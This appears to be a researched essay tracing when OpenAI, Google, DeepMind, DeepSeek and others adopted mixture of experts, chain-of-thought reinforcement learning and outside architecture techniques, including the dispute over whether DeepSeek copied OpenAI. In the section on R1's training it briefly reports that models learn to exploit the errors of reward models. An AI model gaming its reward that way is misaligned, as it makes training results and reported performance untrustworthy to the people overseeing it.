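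Amodei knew what Anthropic was using, so it would be odd for him to call the work "genuine and impressive" if Anthropic had been doing the same for a year. He also had reasons to play DeepSeek down, since it was a competitor and he was arguing that US export controls on chips were working. He did play it down elsewhere in the essay, describing V3 as an expected point on a trend of falling costs. His praise is therefore more believable than his criticism. The caveat is harder to interpret, because he may not have known what OpenAI and Google had, or he may have been avoiding any hint about Anthropic's own methods.

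DeepSeek-V2, which DeepSeek had described earlier in 2024, already used both latent attention and the finer-grained experts, so a US lab using either technique by January 2025 could have read about it. Establishing prior internal use would require evidence from before DeepSeek's own publications, and Amodei offered none. In his caveat, he left the question open without claiming prior use.

Mixture of experts is a poor example of outsiders rediscovering a leading lab's secret invention. Google published the idea before any flagship model is known to have used it, OpenAI probably hid its own use of it, and outsiders later improved it in public. OpenAI's private advantage was knowing that the design worked in a model as large as GPT-4. It knew this about ten months before the rumors spread and 16 months before outsiders could inspect a strong example, Mixtral.

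## When did OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek begin reinforcement learning on chains of thought?

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers and was trained with reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. Its rivals released similar models over the next five months. Researchers at Stanford and Google had already published a version of the basic method in March 2022, and DeepMind had tested it on a 70-billion-parameter model by November 2022. OpenAI's starting date is harder to establish because its announcement did not reveal the algorithm and most of the earlier evidence comes from unnamed insiders.

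### How the training works

The method needs problems with known answers. The model writes several complete solutions to one problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the tokens in the better solutions more likely and those in the others less likely. Nobody has to write an example solution or judge the reasoning. The method is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the name Lambert uses in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

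The best-known algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in February 2024. GRPO gives each solution an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the model's other attempts at the same problem:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for solution i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Suppose a model makes four attempts to multiply 17 by 24, and only one reaches the right answer, 408. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

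| Solution | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 368 | 0 | −0.58 |

The single success counts three times as much as each failure. If three solutions had been right, each would have had an advantage of 0.58, and the one mistake would have had −1.73. The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because every reward equals the mean. The standard deviation is then zero, so *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on training models to use software tools in mathematics, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

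Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so a pointless step in solution 1 becomes more likely along with the useful ones. This effect mostly averages out over thousands of problems, because useful steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of solutions can move the model. For each token, it maximizes

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

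where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range. If ε is 0.2 and a token in solution 1 had a probability of 30%, raising it above 36% brings no further benefit. For a token in a wrong solution, the corresponding floor is 24%. A separate drift penalty works much like the one in RLHF.

The clipping comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that developers had widely used for RLHF. PPO also trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory.

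### Public experiments from 2022 to early 2024

In *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) at Stanford and Google gave a model a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They discarded the solutions with wrong answers, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they told it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there, so that it could also learn from harder questions.

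Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Trained with STaR, it scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 60.0% when trained to answer directly. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger had scored 73.0%. The researchers also showed that STaR approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This makes it a reasonable choice for the first published example of reinforcement learning on chains of thought, although similar methods came earlier. STaR drew on a 2017 technique called expert iteration. Earlier in 2022, Stanislas Polu, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and others had used a similar loop to train a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof.

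DeepMind tried the idea on a much stronger model in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). The 70-billion-parameter model, which came from the Chinchilla research, wrote 96 solutions to each grade-school problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the right answer. The share of wrong answers fell from 41.5% to 23.5%. Training on solutions written by people gave almost the same result, 22.3%, but led to fewer reasoning errors. Among problems the model got right, its reasoning contained a mistake in about 20% after training on final answers alone and 11% after training on human solutions, though these estimates are noisy. DeepMind's best system, which added a reward model, got 12.7% of the answers wrong.

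Reinforcement learning on final answers saved the work of writing solutions, but it did not produce models that reasoned better than those trained by imitation. A manager reading these results in 2022 would not have seen an obvious breakthrough.

Neither group's basic loop learned from wrong solutions. In January 2024, *ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues), from the Chinese company ByteDance, did so using PPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer that was at least a number, and 0 for no answer. On grade-school problems, this raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model CodeLLAMA from 43.6% to 53.3%, while a similar procedure that kept only right solutions reached 44.7%. With a second model, Galactica, the difference almost disappeared (48.1% against 47.8%), so the benefit of learning from mistakes was not consistent. Each experiment ran on eight GPUs, which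 a university group could afford.

A month later, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 solutions to each. They scored the solutions with a reward model trained on checks of final answers, rather than with the checks themselves. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

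All four groups used GSM8K, a grade-school math test, so their results can be roughly compared. The starting points differ, because the first two models had only seen worked examples in a prompt, while the last two had already trained on written solutions.

| Work | Parameters | Learned from wrong solutions? | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues, March 2022 | 6 billion | No | 3.1% | 10.7% |
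| Uesato and colleagues, November 2022 | 70 billion | No | 58.5% | 76.5% |
| Luong and colleagues, January 2024 | 7 billion | Yes | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| Shao and colleagues, February 2024 | 7 billion | Yes | 82.9% | 88.2% |

These gains were useful, but they did not suggest that a model would rival experts seven months later. ByteDance and DeepSeek both capped solutions at 1,024 tokens, less than two pages of text, so their models had little room to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Shao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made the right answer more common among a model's attempts but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve at least once in many tries. They concluded that training had made existing abilities more dependable without adding to them. Researchers were still arguing about this two years later. In *Reinforcement Learning with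 Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend the view that the training does encourage better reasoning.

### From Q* to o1

In May 2023, OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a closely related paper that left out reinforcement learning. It compared two kinds of reward model, one trained on whether the final answer was right and one trained on human judgments of each step. OpenAI collected about 800,000 of these judgments. For each test problem, a version of GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions, and each reward model chose one. The model trained on step judgments picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, clearly more than the model trained on final answers.

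The OpenAI researchers wrote that using such a reward model to train GPT-4 itself was "a natural next step", but one they had intentionally left out. This is evidence that OpenAI had the idea by May 2023, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had tried it. The researchers may have left the step out because that work had already begun elsewhere in the company, or they may just have wanted a clean comparison of reward models, in which case it made sense to keep the model that wrote the solutions unchanged.

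Six months later, during the turmoil over Sam Altman's dismissal, Reuters published the first report of a secret OpenAI project, called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that staff had written to the board about a discovery, and that some people at the company saw Q* as a possible breakthrough. One unnamed person told Reuters that the new model could solve grade-school math problems when given vast computing resources. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the model's abilities, and its report did not describe the method.

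Solving grade-school mathematics problems was no longer impressive by then, since DeepMind's best system had answered 87% of them correctly a year earlier. If the account is accurate, OpenAI's researchers must have been excited by how the model learned, or how quickly it was improving, rather than by its score.

Reuters returned to the subject in July 2024 with better evidence, from insiders and from an internal document it had seen in May. Tong and Paul (2024), in *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*, reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q*. One source described it as a special form of post-training, and one likened it to STaR. Two others had watched demonstrations earlier that year of what OpenAI staff called Q*, and had seen it answer science and mathematics questions that were too hard for the models then on sale. The document described what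 OpenAI wanted Strawberry to do, but not how it worked.

On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg that the model had been called Strawberry internally, which connects Q* to o1 through press reports. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes the results to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that trained the model to use its chain of thought productively. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved about a tenth of the problems on a difficult American high-school mathematics exam. The preview solved 45%, and the stronger o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74%.

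OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on that exam, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and one against the compute used while answering. Accuracy rose steadily in both. But OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of compute. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly, it said, to keep a competitive advantage.

In 2023, Q* might have been mainly a way of searching among many solutions with a reward model, as in the May 2023 paper. OpenAI might have added large-scale reinforcement learning later and kept the code name. The source who mentioned STaR was speaking in 2024, so they might have been describing the later method.

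Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on MathGen, a team trying to improve the models at mathematics, according to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, which dates the Strawberry breakthrough to 2023. Reuters had already mentioned a "Math Gen" team in its 2023 report. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, recalled in *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, that the company had been working on reasoning "for years" before it spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in a few months. However, "reasoning" covers much more than one training method, and McGrew was describing the success of a group he had led.

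### What Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had

Google's documented test of reinforcement learning on chains of thought came before the earliest rumored test at OpenAI. DeepMind ran its experiment in 2022, and Yuhuai Wu, one of STaR's two lead authors, worked at Google Research. Google's work over the following two years is mostly unknown. Tong and Paul mention in passing that Google, Meta and Microsoft were also experimenting with ways to improve reasoning.

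In April 2025, Denny Zhou, a Google DeepMind researcher who had helped to introduce chain-of-thought prompting, gave a lecture at Stanford. His slides, *LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, 2025), cite STaR as an early attempt and ByteDance's paper for reinforcement learning proper. They include a solution written by Gemini 2.0's thinking mode in December 2024, but no date for Google's first internal experiments. Zhou credited outsiders rather than Google, but this is only weak evidence against earlier work there, since he would have had to leave any confidential projects out of a public lecture.

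DeepSeek's February 2024 paper describes a test on a small model. DeepSeek must have begun the work before then, but probably not long before, since it published the algorithm instead of keeping it private.

The evidence for Anthropic is one sentence in a January 2025 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that Anthropic, DeepSeek and many other companies had found that reinforcement learning on chains of thought greatly improves performance on mathematics, coding competitions and similar tasks. He described it as a new focus of scaling in 2024 but did not say when Anthropic had started. He published the essay nine days after DeepSeek released R1, so the sentence alone does not show that Anthropic started before DeepSeek's recipe was public. Anthropic very probably did, because it released its own reasoning model so soon afterward.

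The table grades each piece of evidence by the standards used for the earlier cases.

| Source | What it supports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | DeepMind had tested the method by November 2022 | Documented |
| Lightman and colleagues | OpenAI had the idea by May 2023 | Documented |
| Reuters | OpenAI had a reasoning project called Q* in November 2023 | Credibly reported |
| TechCrunch | The breakthrough came in 2023 | Only claimed |
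| Sequoia Capital | OpenAI had worked on reasoning "for years" | Only claimed |
| Shao and colleagues | DeepSeek had tested the method by February 2024 | Documented |
| Tong and Paul | Q* became Strawberry | Credibly reported |
| Tong and Paul | Strawberry resembled STaR | Only claimed, by one source |
| Metz | Strawberry became o1 | Credibly reported |
| OpenAI | OpenAI had used the method at scale by September 2024 | Documented |
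| Zhou | Google had a thinking model in December 2024 | Documented, with no internal start date |
| Amodei | Anthropic had seen large gains by January 2025 | Only claimed |

### Five months of releases

Three other developers released reasoning models within 24 weeks of o1-preview.

| Model | Developer | Release date | Days after o1-preview | Full recipe published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite preview | DeepSeek | November 20, 2024 | 69 | No |
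| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 19, 2024 | 98 | No |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 130 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 165 | No |

McGrew described this as reasoning spreading from OpenAI to the others. The speed is equally consistent with his account and with prior work at the other companies. DeepSeek had published GRPO nine months before R1-Lite, so it already had a working algorithm, even if it also took something from OpenAI. Amodei dates the training of DeepSeek's V3 model, on which R1 was based, to November and December 2024. If he is right, R1-Lite almost certainly used an older model, and DeepSeek had used the method at least twice before it finished R1.

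The training was also cheap at that stage, which helps to explain how several companies could catch up so fast. Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for "huge gains", and that these amounts were small for every developer. A company that already had a strong pretrained model could therefore run many trials in a few weeks. The starting model matters because a weak one may produce too few correct solutions to learn from. Zelikman and colleagues had found this with GPT-2, which could not improve itself with their loop even in arithmetic.

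### Two estimates of the lead time

OpenAI's lead time depends on which publication counts as the first adequate description. STaR (March 2022) was the first published version of the idea. The R1 paper (January 2025) was the first publication discussed here to give a full recipe for training a large model this way. The table below gives both lead times in months. A negative number means that the lab started after the publication.

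| Use of the method | Known or reported by | Lead over STaR | Lead over the R1 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at DeepMind | November 2022 | −8 | 26 |
| Test at OpenAI | November 2023 | −20 | 14 |
| Test at DeepSeek | February 2024 | −23 | 11 |
| Product from OpenAI | September 2024 | −30 | 4 |
| Product from DeepSeek | November 2024 | −32 | 2 |
| Product from Google | December 2024 | −33 | 1 |
| Product from Anthropic | February 2025 | −35 | −1 |

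The test dates are the latest that the evidence allows, so the labs may have started earlier. OpenAI's date of November 2023 could also be too early, because it assumes that Q* already used reinforcement learning on chains of thought. If it didn't, OpenAI's lead over the R1 paper could have been less than 14 months, but it was at least four months, the time between OpenAI's first product and the paper. If the breakthrough came at the very start of 2023, the lead was about two years.

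OpenAI has no documented or credibly reported use of the technique before STaR was published. Its use began afterward, as it did with mixture of experts. But OpenAI was first to release a product, and it was between four months and about two years ahead of the R1 paper. OpenAI was behind one paper and ahead of the other because the two papers gave readers different knowledge. A reader of STaR could reproduce the training loop, but the paper tested it on a 6-billion-parameter model that solved roughly one grade-school problem in ten. It gave no evidence that the method would keep producing gains in a strong model with far more training and much longer solutions.

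The starting point could also fall between these two if learning from wrong solutions is essential to the technique. ByteDance's paper of January 2024 would then be the first adequate description among the works described here. OpenAI's lead would be about two months counted from the Q* report, or up to a year if OpenAI started at the beginning of 2023. But these estimates rely on the same uncertain assumption about what Q* was, and ByteDance's results did not consistently show that wrong solutions helped.

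OpenAI's main advantage in early 2024 was probably its evidence that scaling up this training worked, rather than the algorithm itself. It revealed much of that evidence in the two charts in its September announcement. Zhou told his Stanford audience that a reliable way of checking answers matters more than the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm, and later developers freely changed the algorithm's details. *AgentMath*, for example, kept GRPO's advantage formula but dropped the drift penalty.

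DeepMind's 26-month lead over the R1 paper is the longest in the table, but Google released its first thinking model three months after OpenAI. DeepMind had tested the method on one set of grade-school problems, found that it did about as well as imitation, and published the result. When a long lead time is counted from a small test like this, the lab may have had the technique early without yet knowing how useful it was.

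## Did DeepSeek find its reasoning method independently of OpenAI?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview, and R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI soon suggested that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Even if that is true, DeepSeek could still have worked out the training method itself. The evidence suggests it mostly did, but learned from OpenAI that the method was worth pursuing at scale.

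### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of its V3 model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program rewarded correct final answers and correct formatting, and DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm used these rewards to adjust the model's weights. DeepSeek did not use a reward model for these questions because it had found that models learn to exploit the errors of reward models.

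R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its solutions grew much longer, although no reward depended on length. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training but became common after about step 8,000, as the model reconsidered its work more often. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution at about step 8,200, which may explain part of that change.

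R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. DeepSeek used a longer recipe for R1:

1. It fine-tuned the V3 base model on a few thousand readable solutions, made by rewriting correct ones from R1-Zero.
2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It collected good solutions from the resulting model, added examples of writing and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples.
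4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 50.0% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
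| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. On the 2025 AIME, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. The exam took place after R1's release, so memorized answers do not explain R1's results. The training described above cost about $294,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU hour, excluding the base model and earlier trials.

### Signs of independent work

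DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, but the method had produced only modest gains on a small model. DeepSeek still had to find out what would happen with a much stronger model, much longer solutions and rewards based directly on checked answers.

The failures that Guo and colleagues report are better evidence of independence. They tried scoring each reasoning step, as OpenAI had done in its May 2023 paper, and decided that the benefits did not justify the extra computation. They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that explores many possible continuations, but ran into trouble because text has far more possible continuations than a board game. Their first trials of reinforcement learning, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, did not meaningfully improve results on the AIME. A team that had OpenAI's method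 would have had little reason to run these experiments, although the only account of the failures is DeepSeek's own.

Mark Chen, who was leading research at OpenAI, wrote in late January 2025 that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1, so his statement is good evidence that the two methods overlap. He was less able to judge whether DeepSeek had found the ideas independently, since he was relying on its paper. But he had no obvious reason to favor a competitor, which makes his claim more believable.

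Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, presented a similar model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Moonshot also applied reinforcement learning to long chains of thought, without tree search or step-by-step reward models, and reported 77.5% on the 2024 AIME. Neither company could have learned the method from the other's paper, but both could have read OpenAI's announcement four months earlier and may have been responding to it.

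### Did DeepSeek succeed before o1?

OpenAI released o1 on September 12, 2024, so any large gains DeepSeek achieved before then could not have resulted from that release. One sentence in DeepSeek's paper seems to suggest that it had achieved such gains. The sentence describes experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2024, "prior to the launch of the first reasoning model, OpenAI-o1". Reinforcement learning raised this model's AIME score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

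The sentence is ambiguous, however, and the experiment was more likely a later check. DeepSeek says it wanted a base model that could not have been trained on reasoning from o1, so "prior" may refer to the base model's release, not the experiment. An August success would also be hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's early failure on a 7-billion-parameter model, unless the model that failed was weaker.

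DeepSeek also seems to have scaled up after o1. Guo and colleagues write that promising results on a model with about 30 billion parameters gave them the confidence to train the full-sized ones. The smaller model was probably Qwen2.5-32B, the one of that size they report results for. Alibaba released it on September 19, 2024, a week after o1-preview. DeepSeek may have had earlier successes that it did not date, but the paper does not clearly establish any.

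### OpenAI's accusations

In January 2025, OpenAI and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, both suggested that DeepSeek had copied from ChatGPT through distillation. Neither disclosed specific evidence, according to AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI would struggle to prove the claim without DeepSeek's internal data. It also suggested that o1's step-by-step answers could have been enough to help train a rival, even though OpenAI hid the underlying reasoning.

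DeepSeek could have used o1's answers in R1's two rounds of fine-tuning, but the visible answers left out most of the trial and error that DeepSeek's models learned to write. DeepSeek says R1-Zero had no fine-tuning stage where such answers could have been added, so R1-Zero could have depended on copied o1 reasoning only if DeepSeek misdescribed its training.

OpenAI made more specific accusations in a memo to a US House committee on February 12, 2026. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including "obfuscated third-party routers" (The News, citing Reuters). It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Bloomberg account in the Taipei Times (2026) describes the memo as a warning about DeepSeek's methods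 for training the next generation of R1, so the memo is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained the original R1.

Mahmood (2026) went further in written testimony to the same committee, stating that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack" and that DeepSeek's own paper described using external data to improve R1. But the paper does not report deliberate training on OpenAI's outputs. The distillation it describes went from R1 to smaller models built by Alibaba and Meta.

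Google and Anthropic also published reports on distillation in 2026, and Toner (2026) cited them in Senate testimony alongside OpenAI's letter. These reports make it more plausible that developers copy outputs this way, but they do not establish that DeepSeek did so for R1. The allegation that DeepSeek deliberately distilled OpenAI's models to make R1 is "only claimed", because the public evidence is a competitor's account.

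### What DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

DeepSeek did admit to a less direct influence. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek says that some of the web pages used for pretraining contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, but that it did not include them intentionally. It gives the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024. If that date is right, the answers came from GPT-4o or earlier models, not o1.

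OpenAI's text might still have helped by improving the base model's guesses, though nobody has measured how much. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the referees, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that if the right answer is among a model's 15 or so most probable guesses, reinforcement learning can move it to the top.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had not used OpenAI examples, but he thought other labs' replication attempts showed that the recipe was probably good enough without them. Even if it was, DeepSeek could still have used them.

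Outsiders still cannot check the training data. The paper says DeepSeek has released the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning "to the public at xxx", with a placeholder for the address. It also says DeepSeek attached the data for the review, so the referees may have had more to examine than later readers.

### Four things a follower can receive

The second company to develop a technique can get four things from the first: the knowledge that it works, the general method, the detailed recipe, and training data.

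| What DeepSeek could have received from OpenAI | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Knowledge that the training works at scale | Very probably received in September 2024 |
| General method | Mostly public already, partly through DeepSeek's own work |
| Detailed recipe | No evidence of a transfer |
| Training data | Some older OpenAI text, through web pages; deliberate copying is only claimed |

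OpenAI's announcement of o1 was most useful as evidence that the training worked and that results kept improving with more compute. It also included a few complete chains of thought that showed the model abandoning one approach and trying another. A company that had a suitable algorithm but disappointing results from small models now had a strong reason to try again with larger ones.

OpenAI did not say whether checking final answers was enough, whether the system needed tree search, or how large the starting model had to be. DeepSeek's failed attempts addressed these questions, which suggests that it had to find the answers itself. It therefore seems to have developed its method and recipe largely independently, but its decision to invest heavily in them was probably influenced by OpenAI.

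### What R1 gave other developers

Before R1, the developers that followed o1 most successfully were companies with strong models of their own, such as DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba. Much smaller groups could do so after R1 came out. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a project called TinyZero. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and the model learned to check and revise its attempts. They said this cost under $30.

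This task was much easier than the AIME, so the speed of the project shows that the basic method was easy to copy, but it doesn't show that anyone could build R1 in a week. Replications on Alibaba's Qwen models, which many groups used, also call for some caution, because researchers later found that certain Qwen models improved at mathematics even when rewarded at random. Some of the improvement in these experiments may therefore have come from abilities gained in pretraining.

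Matching DeepSeek's results took longer. Its January paper described the method but left out some of the settings needed to make it work well. In March 2025, Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that a basic version of GRPO brought Qwen2.5-32B to only 30% on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same model. They reached 50% after several changes to the training, including looser limits on how far a token's probability could rise in one update. In a later, longer version of its paper, DeepSeek reported that it had set its own clipping limit, ε, to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, far above the common value of 0.2, and warned that a low value can hurt performance.

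R1 also gave other developers a source of training data. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but DeepSeek released R1's weights under a permissive license, so anyone could run the model and collect its full chains of thought. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on R1's solutions, it scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47% when they trained the same model with reinforcement learning alone. A developer with a small model could therefore improve it more by training it on R1's solutions than by repeating DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

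## Which techniques did leading labs take from universities and smaller groups?

FlashAttention and direct preference optimization came from Stanford, rotary position embeddings came from a company in Shenzhen, and the Muon optimizer came from a loose group of researchers competing to train a small model as fast as possible. There is no public evidence that a leading lab used any of the four before its inventors published it. Leading labs' later use of FlashAttention and rotary embeddings is well documented. Their use of direct preference optimization is less well documented, and their use of Muon is hardly documented at all.

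### The parts list of gpt-oss

Labs seldom say which outside techniques they use. An exception is the model card for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI cites a source there for nearly every part of the architecture.

| Component | Purpose | Year of cited work | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Overall design | 2017 | Google |
| Mixture of experts | More parameters for the same compute | 2017–2022 | Google |
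| SwiGLU | Calculation inside each expert | 2020 | Google |
| Grouped-query attention | Smaller key-value cache | 2019, 2023 | Google |
| Alternating attention | Half the layers look back only 128 tokens | 2019, 2020 | OpenAI |
| Normalizing before each block | Stable training | 2019, 2020 | OpenAI and outsiders |
| RMS normalization | A simpler way to normalize | 2019 | University of Edinburgh |
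| Rotary position embeddings | Word order | 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology |
| YaRN | Longer texts | 2023 | Nous Research, EleutherAI and others |
| Learned attention bias | Lets the model attend to nothing | 2023 | Evan Miller's blog; MIT and others |
| FlashAttention | Faster attention | 2022 | Stanford |
| Triton | A language for writing GPU code | 2019 | Harvard |

OpenAI cites its own earlier work for only two of the 12 components. Four came from Google, and outsiders produced the other six.

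Some of these contributions are tiny. Attention normally converts scores into weights that add up to 1, so every attention head has to attend to something, even when no earlier token is relevant. Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of that calculation. In gpt-oss the model learns the extra term, b, separately for each head:

weight of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^b + Σ e^(s_j))

Here s_i is the token's score. If three tokens all score −3, ordinary attention gives each a weight of one third. In Miller's version, where b = 0, the three weights add up to only 0.13, so the head has little effect.

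The card shows that OpenAI was using these techniques by August 2025, but not when it adopted each one or whether its staff had worked out something similar earlier. Open-weight models may also differ from a lab's best private ones. OpenAI had a good reason to build gpt-oss from public parts, since anyone could inspect the result and copy whatever was new. Architecture is also only part of what makes a model good. OpenAI described the pretraining data in general terms and said it trained the models to reason with techniques similar to those behind o3, a private model, without giving the details.

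### Rotary position embeddings

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs a way to mark each token's position. Google's original design added a different pattern of numbers to the token at each position. Jianlin Su of Zhuiyi Technology proposed rotating each token's own numbers instead. He described this first in Chinese blog posts and then in the paper *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, April 2021).

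To decide how much one token should attend to another, the model multiplies a *query* from the first by a key from the second. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, groups the numbers in each into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat plane. It rotates the arrow by an angle of mθ, where m is the token's position and θ is a fixed step. The score for one pair then depends on the distance between the tokens:

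score = |q| · |k| · cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

In this formula, m and n are the positions of the query and key, |q| and |k| are the lengths of their arrows, and φ is the angle between them before rotation. Suppose both arrows have length 1 and start in the same direction, and θ is 10 degrees. At positions 7 and 4, the model rotates them by 70 and 40 degrees, which leaves 30 degrees between them and gives a score of 0.87. At positions 107 and 104 the gap is again 30 degrees, so the score is the same. Other pairs rotate by different angles per token, from one radian down to about a ten-thousandth of a radian. The fast pairs separate neighboring words, and the slow ones separate distant passages.

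Few people would have switched to RoPE because of the paper's own results. RoPE raised a standard translation score from 27.3 to 27.5. It did better than BERT, a 2018 Google model, on three of six tests of language understanding and worse on the other three. Su and colleagues ran all their experiments on two cloud servers with four GPUs each.

Better evidence came from EleutherAI, an online research collective that tested RoPE on larger models. In EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* (2021), a model with about 1.4 billion parameters reached a lower loss with RoPE (2.173) than with the methods used in GPT-3 (2.240) and Google's T5 (2.223). It learned about 30% faster than with GPT-3's method and 10–20% faster than with T5's. RoPE added only 1–3% to the running time. EleutherAI described it as one of the very few published improvements to the transformer that work well across different code and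 tasks.

Google was using rotary position embedding (RoPE) in its PaLM model by April 2022, according to the catalog *Transformer models* (2023), so RoPE went from Su's paper to a flagship training run in at most a year. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls RoPE a core component of modern transformers for language, images and 3D data.

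Parts of rotary position embedding had already been published. Google's 2017 Transformer used the same range of frequencies, and Su and colleagues cite a 2020 paper that represented word positions with complex numbers, which also describe rotations. But GPT-3 used learned position embeddings in 2020, so OpenAI had probably not found anything better by then.

YaRN, which Bowen Peng and colleagues published in 2023, extends RoPE to texts longer than those a model was trained on. Suppose a slow pair turns through a quarter circle over the 4,096 tokens of a training text. Over 131,072 tokens it would turn through eight full circles, reaching angles that never occurred in training. Slowing the pair by a factor of 32 keeps it within the original quarter circle. YaRN slows only the slow pairs, because slowing the fast ones would make the order of neighboring words harder to distinguish. OpenAI used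 YaRN to give gpt-oss a context of 131,072 tokens. But it had already sold a version of GPT-4 with a context of about 32,000 tokens in early 2023, before YaRN appeared, so it must have had some method of its own for long texts.

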